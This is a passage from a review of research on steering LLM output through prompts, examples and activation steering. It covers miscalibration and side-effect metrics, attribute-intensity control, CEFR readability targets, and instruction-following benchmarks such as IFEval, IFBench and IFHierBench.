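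Some outputs also copied the examples' subject matter. One sentiment example ended with a valley full of beautiful plants, and Mistral continued the unrelated opening about ignorance with the health of the ecosystem and "the valley's unique geography". Any example of positive writing also has a topic, and the prompt doesn't specify which parts of the example to imitate.

Other fields have produced similar results. In *CCA Reimagined* (2026), a model that adjusted how fast a computer sends data over a network did worse with one example because it tended to repeat values close to those in the example. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models wrote a controller's messages to pilots. Giving the models a full transcript from another flight brought the wording slightly closer to real transmissions for eight of the nine, but the judged quality of the messages did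 not clearly improve. Closer wording may be what the user wants for an attribute such as style, but it is less useful if the content has to change with each input.

Even correctly labelled examples can reduce accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 labelled sentences from film reviews and asked them to classify another. They then changed some of the examples from "I can say" that a film is wonderful to "I can't say" it, and corrected the labels to match. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below the zero-shot level. The researchers suggest that so many negated examples led the models to treat ordinary sentences as if they were negated too. The study tested classification, not writing, but it shows that examples need to resemble the inputs the model will receive as well as be correct.

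Adding examples to an instruction can still help. *Show and Tell* (2025) compared prompts for controlling the style of computer code. Instructions combined with examples worked best, followed by instructions alone and then examples alone. Instructions also kept their effect better than examples when the model extended its program in a later turn. However, *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) found no significant benefit from adding three examples to very simple instructions.

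Examples helped most consistently when the model had been trained with them. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned T0 to follow constraints, putting five examples before half of the training requests. On kinds of constraint that T0 had not been trained on, examples raised its success rate from 79.8% to 83.4% for political slant, from 83.1% to 87.3% for humour and politeness, and from 82% to 88% for length. The zero-shot scores were already high, so most of the control came from the instruction.

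## Can a prompt change one attribute by the right amount and leave the rest alone?

A request for a slightly more formal email may produce one that reads like a legal contract, or one with the right tone but twice the length. Both would pass a test that checks only whether the new email is formal. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure these two problems separately in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They call a change of the wrong size miscalibration and a change that nobody asked for a side effect.

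### A rewrite as a move through space

Chang and colleagues describe a text by four numbers between 0 and 1, for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Every text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request to rewrite it is a request to move the point. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the text the user wants and $\hat z$ the text the model returns. The steering error is the distance between the last two:

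$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$$

This error has a part along the line of the requested change and a part at right angles to it. If $e = z^* - \hat z$ is the error and $u$ is a vector of length 1 in the requested direction, then

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e \cdot u|}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert} \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e - (e \cdot u)\,u \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

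Miscalibration is the shortfall or overshoot as a share of the change the user requested. Orthogonality is the movement in directions the user did not request, as a share of the change the model made. A perfect rewrite scores 0 on both.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. Difficulty is 0.1 too low and formality is 0.3 too high, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.32$. Miscalibration is the difficulty shortfall divided by the requested change, or $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. The text moved a total distance of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.42$, so orthogonality is $0.3/0.42 \approx 0.71$.

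Orthogonality depends only on the direction of the change, not its size. If the model had raised difficulty and formality by 0.01 each, orthogonality would still be 0.71, though no reader would notice the difference. A model that returns the text unchanged has no side effects, but it also fails to make the requested change. Orthogonality therefore means little without the steering error.

### Harder to read usually meant more formal

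The researchers took 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and recaps of television episodes, and drew 32 goals for each. Each goal was to change three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and leave the fourth alone. They spread the goals evenly, so rare requests like "more formal but shorter" came up as often as common ones. A typical prompt was "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal". In the main comparison, the prompts also included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward.

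Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen points. Returning the text unchanged would be a stricter comparison, with an error of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, judging by how the researchers drew the goals. The rewrites were therefore an improvement but still far from the target. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, with an error of 0.429.

Larger models were better at getting the amount right. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Orthogonality barely improved with size, and even Llama 3.3 had a median of 0.718, which means a typical rewrite changed other attributes about as much as the requested one. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families followed the same pattern. The newest models tested are from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

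The 0.718 score overstates side effects, if that term means changes to attributes the user wanted left alone. Suppose a user wants difficulty to rise by 0.6 and formality by 0.2, and the model raises them by 0.2 and 0.6 instead. Orthogonality is 0.8, although the model changed only the requested attributes, and in the right direction. Each goal in the main test involved three attributes, so the score combines this kind of imbalance with unwanted changes to the fourth.

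The requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality give cleaner evidence. When Llama 3.3 made these texts harder to read, it usually made them more formal too. Its steering error was also higher when the user wanted the two to move in opposite directions, as in "harder to read and less formal" (0.535), than when both were supposed to rise or both to fall (0.404).

The hidden-concept account of prompting would predict this, because difficult writing is usually formal, so a request for one is evidence for the other. But some of the link between difficulty and formality may come from English itself. Replacing "we decided" with "our decision was" makes the text more formal by the measure used here, because it swaps a verb for a noun, and harder, because it adds a syllable. Chang and colleagues did not compare the models with human editors, so it isn't clear how much of the gap a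 skilled writer could avoid.

### Better prompts, more drafts and further training

Chang and colleagues then tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B's results by having it propose edits before rewriting and by adding specific advice, such as using fewer contractions. The best of these prompts lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high with every prompt. The best-calibrated prompt also omitted the instruction to change nothing else. That instruction may have led the model to edit too little.

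Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four rewrites per request, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one. Each further doubling, up to 128 rewrites, lowered the error by at most 0.031. The model could therefore produce good rewrites, but prompting it once seldom yielded one. Choosing the best rewrite also requires a formula to score them all, and nobody has one for an attribute like charm.

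In the third attempt, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the model's weights, rewarding low steering error. This is no longer priming, but it gives an idea of what a model of this size can do. To keep the problem simple, they used only reading difficulty and formality, and each training request changed just one. The table gives averages on texts the model had not seen in training.

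| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one draft | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 drafts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training, one draft | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Orthogonality was low before training because the model hardly changed the texts, returning them word for word in 13.2% of cases, so the low score isn't evidence of skill. After training, the model stopped copying and came much closer to the target, but the share of its movement in directions the prompt didn't ask for stayed about the same.

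The researchers also report that training nearly closed the gap in orthogonality between natural and awkward combinations, from 0.114 to 0.005. But the gap closed mostly because the natural combinations got worse, rising from 0.216 to 0.322, while the awkward ones improved only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317. The smaller gap is therefore weak support for the claim that the model learned to control difficulty and formality independently.

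### How much is "slightly"?

A model can only make a change of the right size if the prompt specifies the size. Chang and colleagues wrote "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5 and no modifier for anything in between. They sorted the results into the same bands before scoring them, so a model did not lose points for missing the exact target if its result was in the right band. However, the prompt did not explain the bands, and some are far from how people ordinarily use these words.

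The scale for length runs from 78 to 1,509 words. On this scale, making a text "longer" without a modifier means adding about 290 to 720 words. Expanding a 200-word Reddit post to 400 words would therefore count as making it only "slightly" longer, although most people would call a doubled text much longer. Reading difficulty runs from US school grade 2.8 to grade 12.9, so "much harder" means a jump of more than five grades, which seems more reasonable.

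Some of the measured miscalibration is therefore disagreement about what words mean, and Chang and colleagues say they expected some disagreement. This affects the evidence on side effects less, because an attribute the user never mentioned should obviously stay the same. But the lowest cut-off is zero, so even a trivial drift may count as a slight change.

### Do the formulas measure what readers mean?

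Chang and colleagues chose simple formulas so that errors by a scoring model would not be mistaken for errors by the model being tested. For reading difficulty they used the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The formality score depends only on parts of speech. It adds the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, subtracts the percentages of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, adds 100 and divides by 2. This probably separates a news report from a chat when the texts are long, but it can give absurd results on short phrases. "The dude with the big nose" gets the maximum of 100, while "I respectfully decline" gets 0.

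One of the paper's examples shows how this can create a side effect that a reader would not recognise. The researchers asked the trained model to make a news story about a fired talent-show judge much more informal. The model filled it with phrases like "totally getting roasted" and "you know?", and the formality score dropped from 56.7 to 39.4. But the filler also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6, making the chatty version nearly three school grades harder than the original by the formula.

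As a check, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B compare each original with its rewrite. It agreed with the formulas on which text was harder to read in 73.2% of pairs, which was more formal in 73.3%, which had more varied vocabulary in 67.0%, and which was longer in 84.1%. Guessing would give about 50%. The low figures may partly reflect errors by Llama, a small model, since it sometimes disagreed with the word count, which is hardly ever wrong about length. The link between difficulty and formality is well established for the scores but less certain for readers, because no people rated the texts.

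Chang and colleagues left style for later work. A named author's style would be harder to put on a scale, because it combines many attributes. A request to write like Hemingway is partly a request for shorter sentences and plainer words, so the change the user wants is hard to separate from side effects.

### Asking for a degree of humour or formality

*To Be or Not to Be?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a prompt can control the length of answers by degrees. Adding "Keep the answer short and concise" to 100 requests cut the combined answers of a Llama 2 chat model by about half, from 14,766 tokens to 7,096. That doesn't help someone who wants answers only a fifth shorter. To get intermediate lengths, Sun and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights to imitate the prompt's effect, then adjusted the strength of those weights.

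Adverbs are the obvious way to tell a model how strongly to express an attribute. In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested ten of them, from "extremely not" to "extremely", on attributes such as anger and formality. GPT-4 picked the answer in each pair that showed the attribute more strongly, and the researchers converted its choices into ratings with the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. They measured how far each adverb's average rating was from its place on an evenly spaced scale.

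The adverbs in the fixed list were poorly spaced. For formality, GPT-4's average error was 1.75 with that list and 0.73 with ten phrases selected for GPT-4 by testing a larger set. Some of the selected phrases were strange. The best description for the fourth-lowest of ten formality levels was "Highly Inappropriate" for GPT-4 and apparently "neutral" for Llama 2 70B. Phrases selected on other models gave GPT-4 an error of 1.29, so a scale that works for one model may not work for another. Activation steering has a similar problem, even though its strength is set with a number. In *Persona Dosing* (2026), the setting that should produce the same moderate level of flattery was 0.38 for a Llama model and 1.11 for a Qwen model.

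More recent results look better at first. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three models for five levels of attributes such as humour, and had GPT-4.1 judge which of two texts had more of the attribute. They compared the resulting order with the requested order, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for no relation. The table gives the average correlations for stories. In each cell, the first number is for prompts that set only this attribute, and the second is for prompts that also set another attribute at a random level.

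| Attribute (other attribute) | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.81, 0.33 | 0.95, 0.74 | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Clarity (politeness) | 0.45, −0.07 | 0.92, 0.29 | 0.89, 0.64 |
| Formality (assertiveness) | 0.93, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.96 | 0.98, 0.96 |

When the prompt set one attribute, the stories from Gemma and Qwen came out in nearly the right order. Adding a second attribute always made the order worse, but by very different amounts. The order for formality hardly changed in these two models, while the order for clarity was nearly lost in Gemma. Clarity may be a special case, since its lowest levels call for unclear writing, which instruction tuning discourages. Lorandi and Belz found that adding a sentiment to the request hardly affected Llama 2's control of topic, so interference isn't inevitable.

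Getting the order right is also much easier than getting the amount right. If a model's five stories differed only slightly in formality but were in the right order, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, therefore measure what they call gain, the slope of the emotion in the text against the emotion requested. A gain of 1 means the text changes exactly as much as the request. They scored pleasantness and energy from −1 to 1 and varied the request across that range. For pleasantness, the correlation between request and result was 0.94, but the gain was only 0.26. A request for the maximum of 1 produced text that scored about 0.19. For energy, the gain was 0.13.

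These gains come from Llama 3.1 8B after Kim and Khalid trained it to match requested emotions, so the gains are not zero-shot. The evidence about prompting comes from replies they sampled from the model before this training. Even the most extreme reply to each request was on average only 0.22 from neutral in pleasantness and 0.13 in energy. The model could not learn from these replies to prefer strong emotion because they contained so little of it.

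The true effect may be smaller than measured. The scoring model was trained on mostly neutral text, and such a model tends to score everything near the middle, so even an ecstatic reply might not get close to 1. A second scoring model gave the same result, but it would have the same bias if it was trained on the same collection. Kim and Khalid did not check the scores with human readers.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, found a similar shortfall with a different kind of judge. They gave Qwen3-8B numerical settings such as "formality: 2/7", and GPT-5-mini rated the results from 1 to 7. Each extra step in the setting raised the rating by only 0.32 on average, so going from the lowest setting to the highest raised it by about two points instead of six. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters, but a rival method scored by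 the same judge reached 0.61 per step. That method is much like classifier-free guidance applied to a single phrase such as "formal".

All these tests give the model one attempt, but a user who finds the text too formal can ask for a less formal version. Zhang and colleagues had 12 people try to reproduce target texts, with as many attempts as they could fit into 15 minutes. With ordinary prompts, the final texts met 3.31 of four preferences on average, compared with 3.61 when people could also use sliders and other controls. The preferences were fairly coarse, such as a formal tone or a certain audience, but the result suggests that users can fix much of what goes wrong with a single prompt by continuing the conversation.

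### Writing for language learners

A reading level from a published standard should be a clearer target than "slightly easier". The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR) has six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced learners. In *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026) had GPT-4o write Arabic essays with several prompts. The simplest prompt contained only a topic, the next added the CEFR level, and others also included words suitable for the level or rules about sentence structure.

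Control was weak when the prompt didn't name a level and best when it gave both the level and a list of words. With both, the essays had a similarity of 0.91 to a profile of the requested level, built from more than 40 features such as sentence length, and an agreement of 0.99 with the expected readability. This still counts as zero-shot control because a word list works without an example essay. The list gives the model specific words to use instead of a vague request for easy vocabulary.

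The scores are less precise than they look. The similarity measure compares the proportions between features, not their sizes, so an essay with half the expected value on every feature would score a perfect 1. The 0.99 comes from comparing averages for each level, which can match well even if many individual essays don't. Computers had also written most of the essays used to build the profiles, so GPT-4o may have been matching another model's B1 writing. The top two levels are almost indistinguishable on the 19-point readability scale, at 12.78 for C1 and 12.93 for C2.

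Simplifying an existing text adds the problem of keeping its meaning. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained for this task, so its results show what is possible with more than a prompt. Evaluators placed 45 of 60 simplified texts at the requested level. Texts written for lower levels were shorter and strayed further from the original meaning, especially when the original was scientific. Some of this loss is unavoidable because a beginner's vocabulary has no words for much of what a scientific article contains. It may therefore be impossible to write a good A1 version that leaves nothing out.

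## How reliably do models follow countable, combined and reworded requirements?

Many recent tests of control combine a writing task with structural constraints. A program can check the results, so researchers can measure how success changes when requests are longer, more complex or just worded differently.

### From IFEval to IFBench

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a test whose design later tests followed. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. One prompt is a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. Under the strict score, an answer passes only if it meets every requirement in its prompt. A program checks these requirements but not whether the answer does the task, so 400 words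 about gardening would pass the sleep prompt.

Strong models now meet almost all the requirements in IFEval. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 95.9% for GPT-5 in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, and the top score on LLM Reference's *IFEval* leaderboard was 96.8 in October 2026.

These scores are weak evidence of zero-shot control, because developers often train models on requirements very similar to those tested. According to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, they usually generate training data for this purpose, and the developers of Nemotron-4 340B built theirs from the types of requirement in IFEval.

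Unfamiliar requirements make a better test. The same paper introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of requirement, such as writing two statements for every question. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned its particular requirements without getting equally good at new ones. Difficulty probably explains some of the gap too, because the researchers deliberately chose challenging requirements. Keeping a ratio of statements to questions, for example, is harder than mentioning a word three times.

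Training a model to follow some types of requirement also helps it follow new ones, but it makes the model's general answers worse. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion weights on IFEval's types of requirement and 29 others that do not appear in IFBench. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, but fell from 33.5% to 21.3% on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, models trained this way tended to prioritize avoiding repetition over the recipe itself.

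### Longer lists of requirements

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 4,000 requests for short business texts, such as a marketing email for earbuds. Each request listed between 1 and 20 requirements from a set of 21, with an average of 10.5, compared with 1.54 in IFEval. Nearly all the models met a clearly smaller share of the requirements when the list had more than 15. With 7 to 15 requirements the results fluctuated, so the choice of requirements seems to have mattered more than their number.

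The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed requirements near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better with later ones. Compliance with some requirements also varied widely between models. When told to organise the text into lists with dashes, Llama 3.3 70B complied 99% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66% and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 only 7%. All seven models used positive language in more than 99% of answers, but marketing copy is usually positive anyway, so this is little evidence of control.

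Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, measured how often models meet requirements by accident. For each writing task, they had a model derive 39 requirements from existing news articles. Articles that a model wrote without seeing the list met 20–30% of the requirements taken from a single article and 50–60% of the more general ones taken from two similar articles.

When its prompt listed the requirements taken from a single article, GPT-5 mini met 89.7% of them. Sharma and colleagues then had each result summarised to a quarter of its length, and the summaries met only 48.4%. They see this as a sign of superficial compliance, such as adding a sentence to say that a story has a happy ending. However, even a good summary leaves out most details, so some of the drop was unavoidable.

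Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, used requirements of a single kind. In their test, IFScale, models write a business report that must include up to 500 given words. At 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Some newer models included all 500 words, so Arize made the list longer. GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at that length, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750.

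### When every requirement has to hold

All these figures are averages over requirements, but a user may need an answer that meets every requirement. Suppose a model meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, about 60% of its answers meet all ten ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). To raise that to 95%, the model would have to meet each requirement about 99.5% of the time. If the failures are not independent, the share of answers that meet all ten could be as high as 95%, if all the failures fell in the same answers, or as low as 50%, if no two did.

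In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) directly tested whether models meet each requirement independently of the others. The prompts combined 1 to 12 requirements from a set of 36, such as avoiding a certain letter, writing exactly three paragraphs or using no word longer than eight letters. Programs checked the answers of 15 models. With eight requirements, the models met each one 41% of the time on average and met all eight in 5.7% of answers.

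This can be consistent with independence, even though $0.41^8$ is less than 0.1%, because the models differ widely. Suppose one model meets 90% of requirements and another meets 10%. Their average is 50%, and $0.5^8$ is only 0.4%. But under independence the better model meets all eight requirements in 43% of its answers, so the two models average more than 20%.

Vasileva avoided this problem by comparing pairs of requirements within each model. The correlation between failures averaged 0.067, where 0 would mean independence. When failures coincided, the requirements mostly concerned the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every requirement that depends on the sentence count.

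The design favoured this result because Vasileva first removed combinations that no text could satisfy (about 98% of the candidates with twelve requirements). Ordinary users don't screen their requests this way. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that tension between instructions grows with their number and is an important cause of declining performance. Purpura and colleagues found mild tension between two requirements. In nearly all the models they tested, answers that included the required keywords were less likely to meet a target for easy reading, probably because many of the keywords were long.

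A bigger problem with the 60% estimate is that the 95% success rate per requirement falls as requirements are added. In Vasileva's tests, each added requirement cut the average success rate per requirement to 92.2% of its previous level. Claude Opus 4.7 declined most slowly, keeping 97.7% of its previous rate with each addition. A model that started at 95% and declined this slowly would meet each of ten requirements only 77% of the time, and all ten about 7% of the time.

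GPT-5.5 did best, meeting every requirement in at least half its answers until there were seven requirements. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. The requirements were hard, since the models met even a single one only about 71% of the time. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

GPT-5.5 can include thousands of given words but has trouble with seven mixed requirements. One reason is the scoring, because a report that includes 99% of 5,000 words is still missing 50. Another is that the requirements differ in kind. A keyword can go almost anywhere, and later text can't undo it, whereas an exact paragraph count depends on the whole text and fails if there is one paragraph too many. Vasileva found that models' ability to meet structural requirements declined about twice as fast as their ability to meet requirements about particular words or letters.

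Other tests with long lists of requirements have similar results. The instructions for AI agents in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reports that the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, along with their layout and place in the prompt. According to Kutomanov, almost no answer from any of the five models followed 80 rules, whatever the layout.

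### Requirements inside other requirements

Software developers often need an answer in several parts, each with its own rules. In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) examined 606 real prompts that specify a format and found that 68% required at least one part nested inside another. They built a test of 600 prompts, split evenly across four levels of nesting. In one example, the model must write a news brief as a JSON object with a headline and three bullet points. The headline must include two given words and be at most 60 characters long, and each bullet point can have at most 15 words. A program finds each part and checks it separately.

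The table shows the percentage of answers that met every requirement.

| Model | No nesting | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The largest drop came with the first level of nesting. Mao and Chen think the training data contains mostly flat lists of requirements. The scoring also makes nesting riskier, because if the program can't find a part, everything inside it fails, however good the writing is. Prompts with more parts presumably have more requirements too, so some of the decline may come from the number of requirements. GPT-5.5 and Claude had another advantage, because Mao and Chen set both to reason at length before answering.

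*CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests requirements that affect content and format at once. In one part of the test, eight models from 2024 and 2025 responded to 64 difficult instructions, each with 2 to 6 requirements. The best model, o3-mini, met 75.5% of the requirements on average but met every requirement in only 16.6% of the instructions.

This is worse than we would expect if the models met or failed each requirement independently. A model that met each requirement 75.5% of the time would then meet all six requirements in an instruction 18.5% of the time, and most of the instructions presumably had fewer than six. Many instructions probably contained one requirement that the models nearly always failed, while they usually met the rest. That requirement was most likely about format or structure, such as a word limit, because the models met 57–67% of those requirements,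 compared with 80–99% of those about content.

Gemini 2.5 Pro met slightly more requirements than o3-mini (75.8%) but met all of them for only 6.4% of instructions. With 64 instructions, that gap amounts to six or seven cases. Xue and colleagues also relied partly on a model as judge, and such judges can greatly overestimate success. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten requirements in which a judge model gave a success rate of 65.7% and a program gave 21.3%.

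### The same request in other words

Dong and colleagues tested whether a model that passes an IFEval prompt also passes close variants of it. They had a language model write nine variants of each prompt: three reworded it, three added a compatible requirement that did not count towards the score, and three changed it slightly, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model got credit only if it passed the original and all nine variants.

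GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on all ten versions. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Passing all ten versions of a prompt is harder than passing one, even if the wording makes no difference. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It actually passed all ten 78.4% of the time, so its failures must have clustered on certain prompts. Rewording alone caused the fewest failures. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings 90.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the original and the three versions with an added requirement. A user who rephrases a clear request will usually get the same result.

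In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of 10. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3 8B fail many prompts that it had passed. Since the new limit is looser, the change in wording must have led the model to write different, longer answers.

### Why exact lengths are difficult

Exact counts were among the hardest requirements in IFHierBench. The table gives the percentage of cases in which models got the number exactly right.

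| Model | Characters | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.2 | 87.2 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.8 | 80.6 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.5 | 37.0 | 62.0 |
| All seven models | 53.5 | 67.3 | 81.4 |

The best scores are much higher than those of 2023 models such as Mistral 7B, which wrote exactly five words only 12% of the time in Ashok and Póczos's test. But the other four models in IFHierBench, including DeepSeek-R1, got exact word counts right less than half the time.

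To write exactly 50 words, a model has to work out how many it has written from the text so far, and do so again for each token, because ordinary text contains no running total. It also has to plan the ending, because it can't go back and shorten the beginning if it has written 47 words and the sentence needs six more. Characters are harder to count than words because the model receives "bakery" as one or two tokens instead of six letters. Sentences are easier because there are fewer of them and each one ends with punctuation.

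Training probably matters too. Mao and Chen point out that IFEval includes word counts but not exact character counts, so developers have had less reason to train models on character counts.

A prompt alone can supply the missing total by asking the model for a written countdown. The model numbers each word by how many remain, as in "3 fresh 2 warm 1 bread", and a program later removes the numbers. Each number depends only on the one before it, so the model doesn't have to keep a hidden count, and the text shows how many words are left. This should make exact word counts much easier, but it makes the output longer and more expensive, and the numbers between words could make the prose less natural. It wouldn't help with character counts unless the model also spelled out each word.

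Reasoning before answering lets a model draft and count. Dong and colleagues found that with higher reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini passed all ten versions of a prompt more often, but Qwen3 32B became less reliable. In Vasileva's tests, asking models to plan first did not increase the number of requirements they could handle, but letting them correct their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, increased it by one or two. Elder and colleagues also revised answers after the model had written them. As a result, the share of instructions followed rose by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

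When a program can check the result, generating several answers is often the simplest solution. With three attempts at each prompt, Qwen3 4B passed all ten versions more often than Llama 3.3 70B did with one attempt.

### Telling a model what not to write

Strong models mostly leave out words they are told to avoid, even though the prompt normally has to contain those words, which could make them more likely to appear. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o kept forbidden words out of 95% of its answers and avoided commas every time, but it met requirements on the number of sentences only 73% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided forbidden words in more than 99% of the texts that Purpura and colleagues collected.

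Weaker models did worse in the same test. Llama 3.3 70B avoided the forbidden words 81% of the time and Mixtral 75%, although both included required words about 90% of the time or more. Naming the forbidden words in the prompt may have caused some of these failures, but the words were relevant to the product, so the models might have used them anyway. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to count how often the words appear when the prompt doesn't mention them.

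Models still follow prohibitions well when a prompt contains other demands. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while also doing increasingly difficult tasks. Success fell by up to 50% for things the models had to do at the end of an answer but hardly at all for prohibitions. Vasileva likewise found that avoiding a letter was one of three requirements that models followed almost as well when others were added. Models can obey this kind of prohibition without counting or timing anything, because they only have to avoid certain tokens at each step.

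Models are less reliable at following prohibitions that require judgement. Purpura and colleagues told models to avoid superlatives such as "best" unless a source supported them, and compliance ranged from 66% to 79%. Unsupported superlatives are common in advertising, so the models had to depart from their usual way of writing as well as decide which claims had support.

### Requests that fade over a conversation

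A user may set a style in the first message and expect it to last. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep following such requirements, using ones from real chats, such as "All responses must be snarky". A judge model checked every reply from 11 models in simulated conversations with 50 user messages. Success fell by an average of 26% between the first reply and the last when models had one requirement from the start, and by 38% when they had three.

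When users added requirements one at a time, up to three, success fell by 63%. Much of this drop was to be expected, because the last reply had to meet three requirements and the first only one. But soon after users added the third, success was also lower than in conversations that had all three from the start, so part of the drop came from adding requirements later.

The decline was smaller for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11, which lost up to 12% with a single requirement. When a conversation became too long for a model's context, the researchers kept only a sliding window of it. This may have cut off the original instruction and caused some of the average decline.

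Replacing an old requirement with a new one brought success back to its original level, although success then fell faster than before. Models can therefore still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, which suggests that simply repeating a request could help. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a test with conversations of up to 20 turns, in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22 percentage points.

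Reminders may not always be enough, because a model can break a requirement it can still recall. In the brainstorming conversations of *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), Gemini Flash-Lite recalled its requirements almost perfectly after every turn. But when the user's messages put pressure on it, it failed to follow them properly in 42% of conversations at the first turn, 79% at the second and 87% at the fifth. GPT-5.4's failure rate under the same pressure never exceeded about 21%.

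## Does intervening on a model's activations control text better than prompting?

In most direct comparisons, written instructions have controlled text better than activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations. Some of the most successful steering methods work by copying what a prompt does. A prompt's influence can fade over a long conversation, however, and a user can change its strength only by rewording it. Steering seems to avoid both problems because it adds the vector at every token, and a single number sets the vector's size. The vector also takes up no space in the context.

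### Making and applying a steering vector

To make a vector for formality, researchers run the model on a set of formal texts and a set of informal ones and record its activations at one layer. The steering vector $z$ is the difference between the two averages:

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h(x_i^-)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation on text $x$, the texts $x_i^+$ are formal, and the texts $x_i^-$ are informal. During generation, the program replaces each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha z$. A larger $\alpha$ should make the output more formal, and a negative $\alpha$ should make it less formal.

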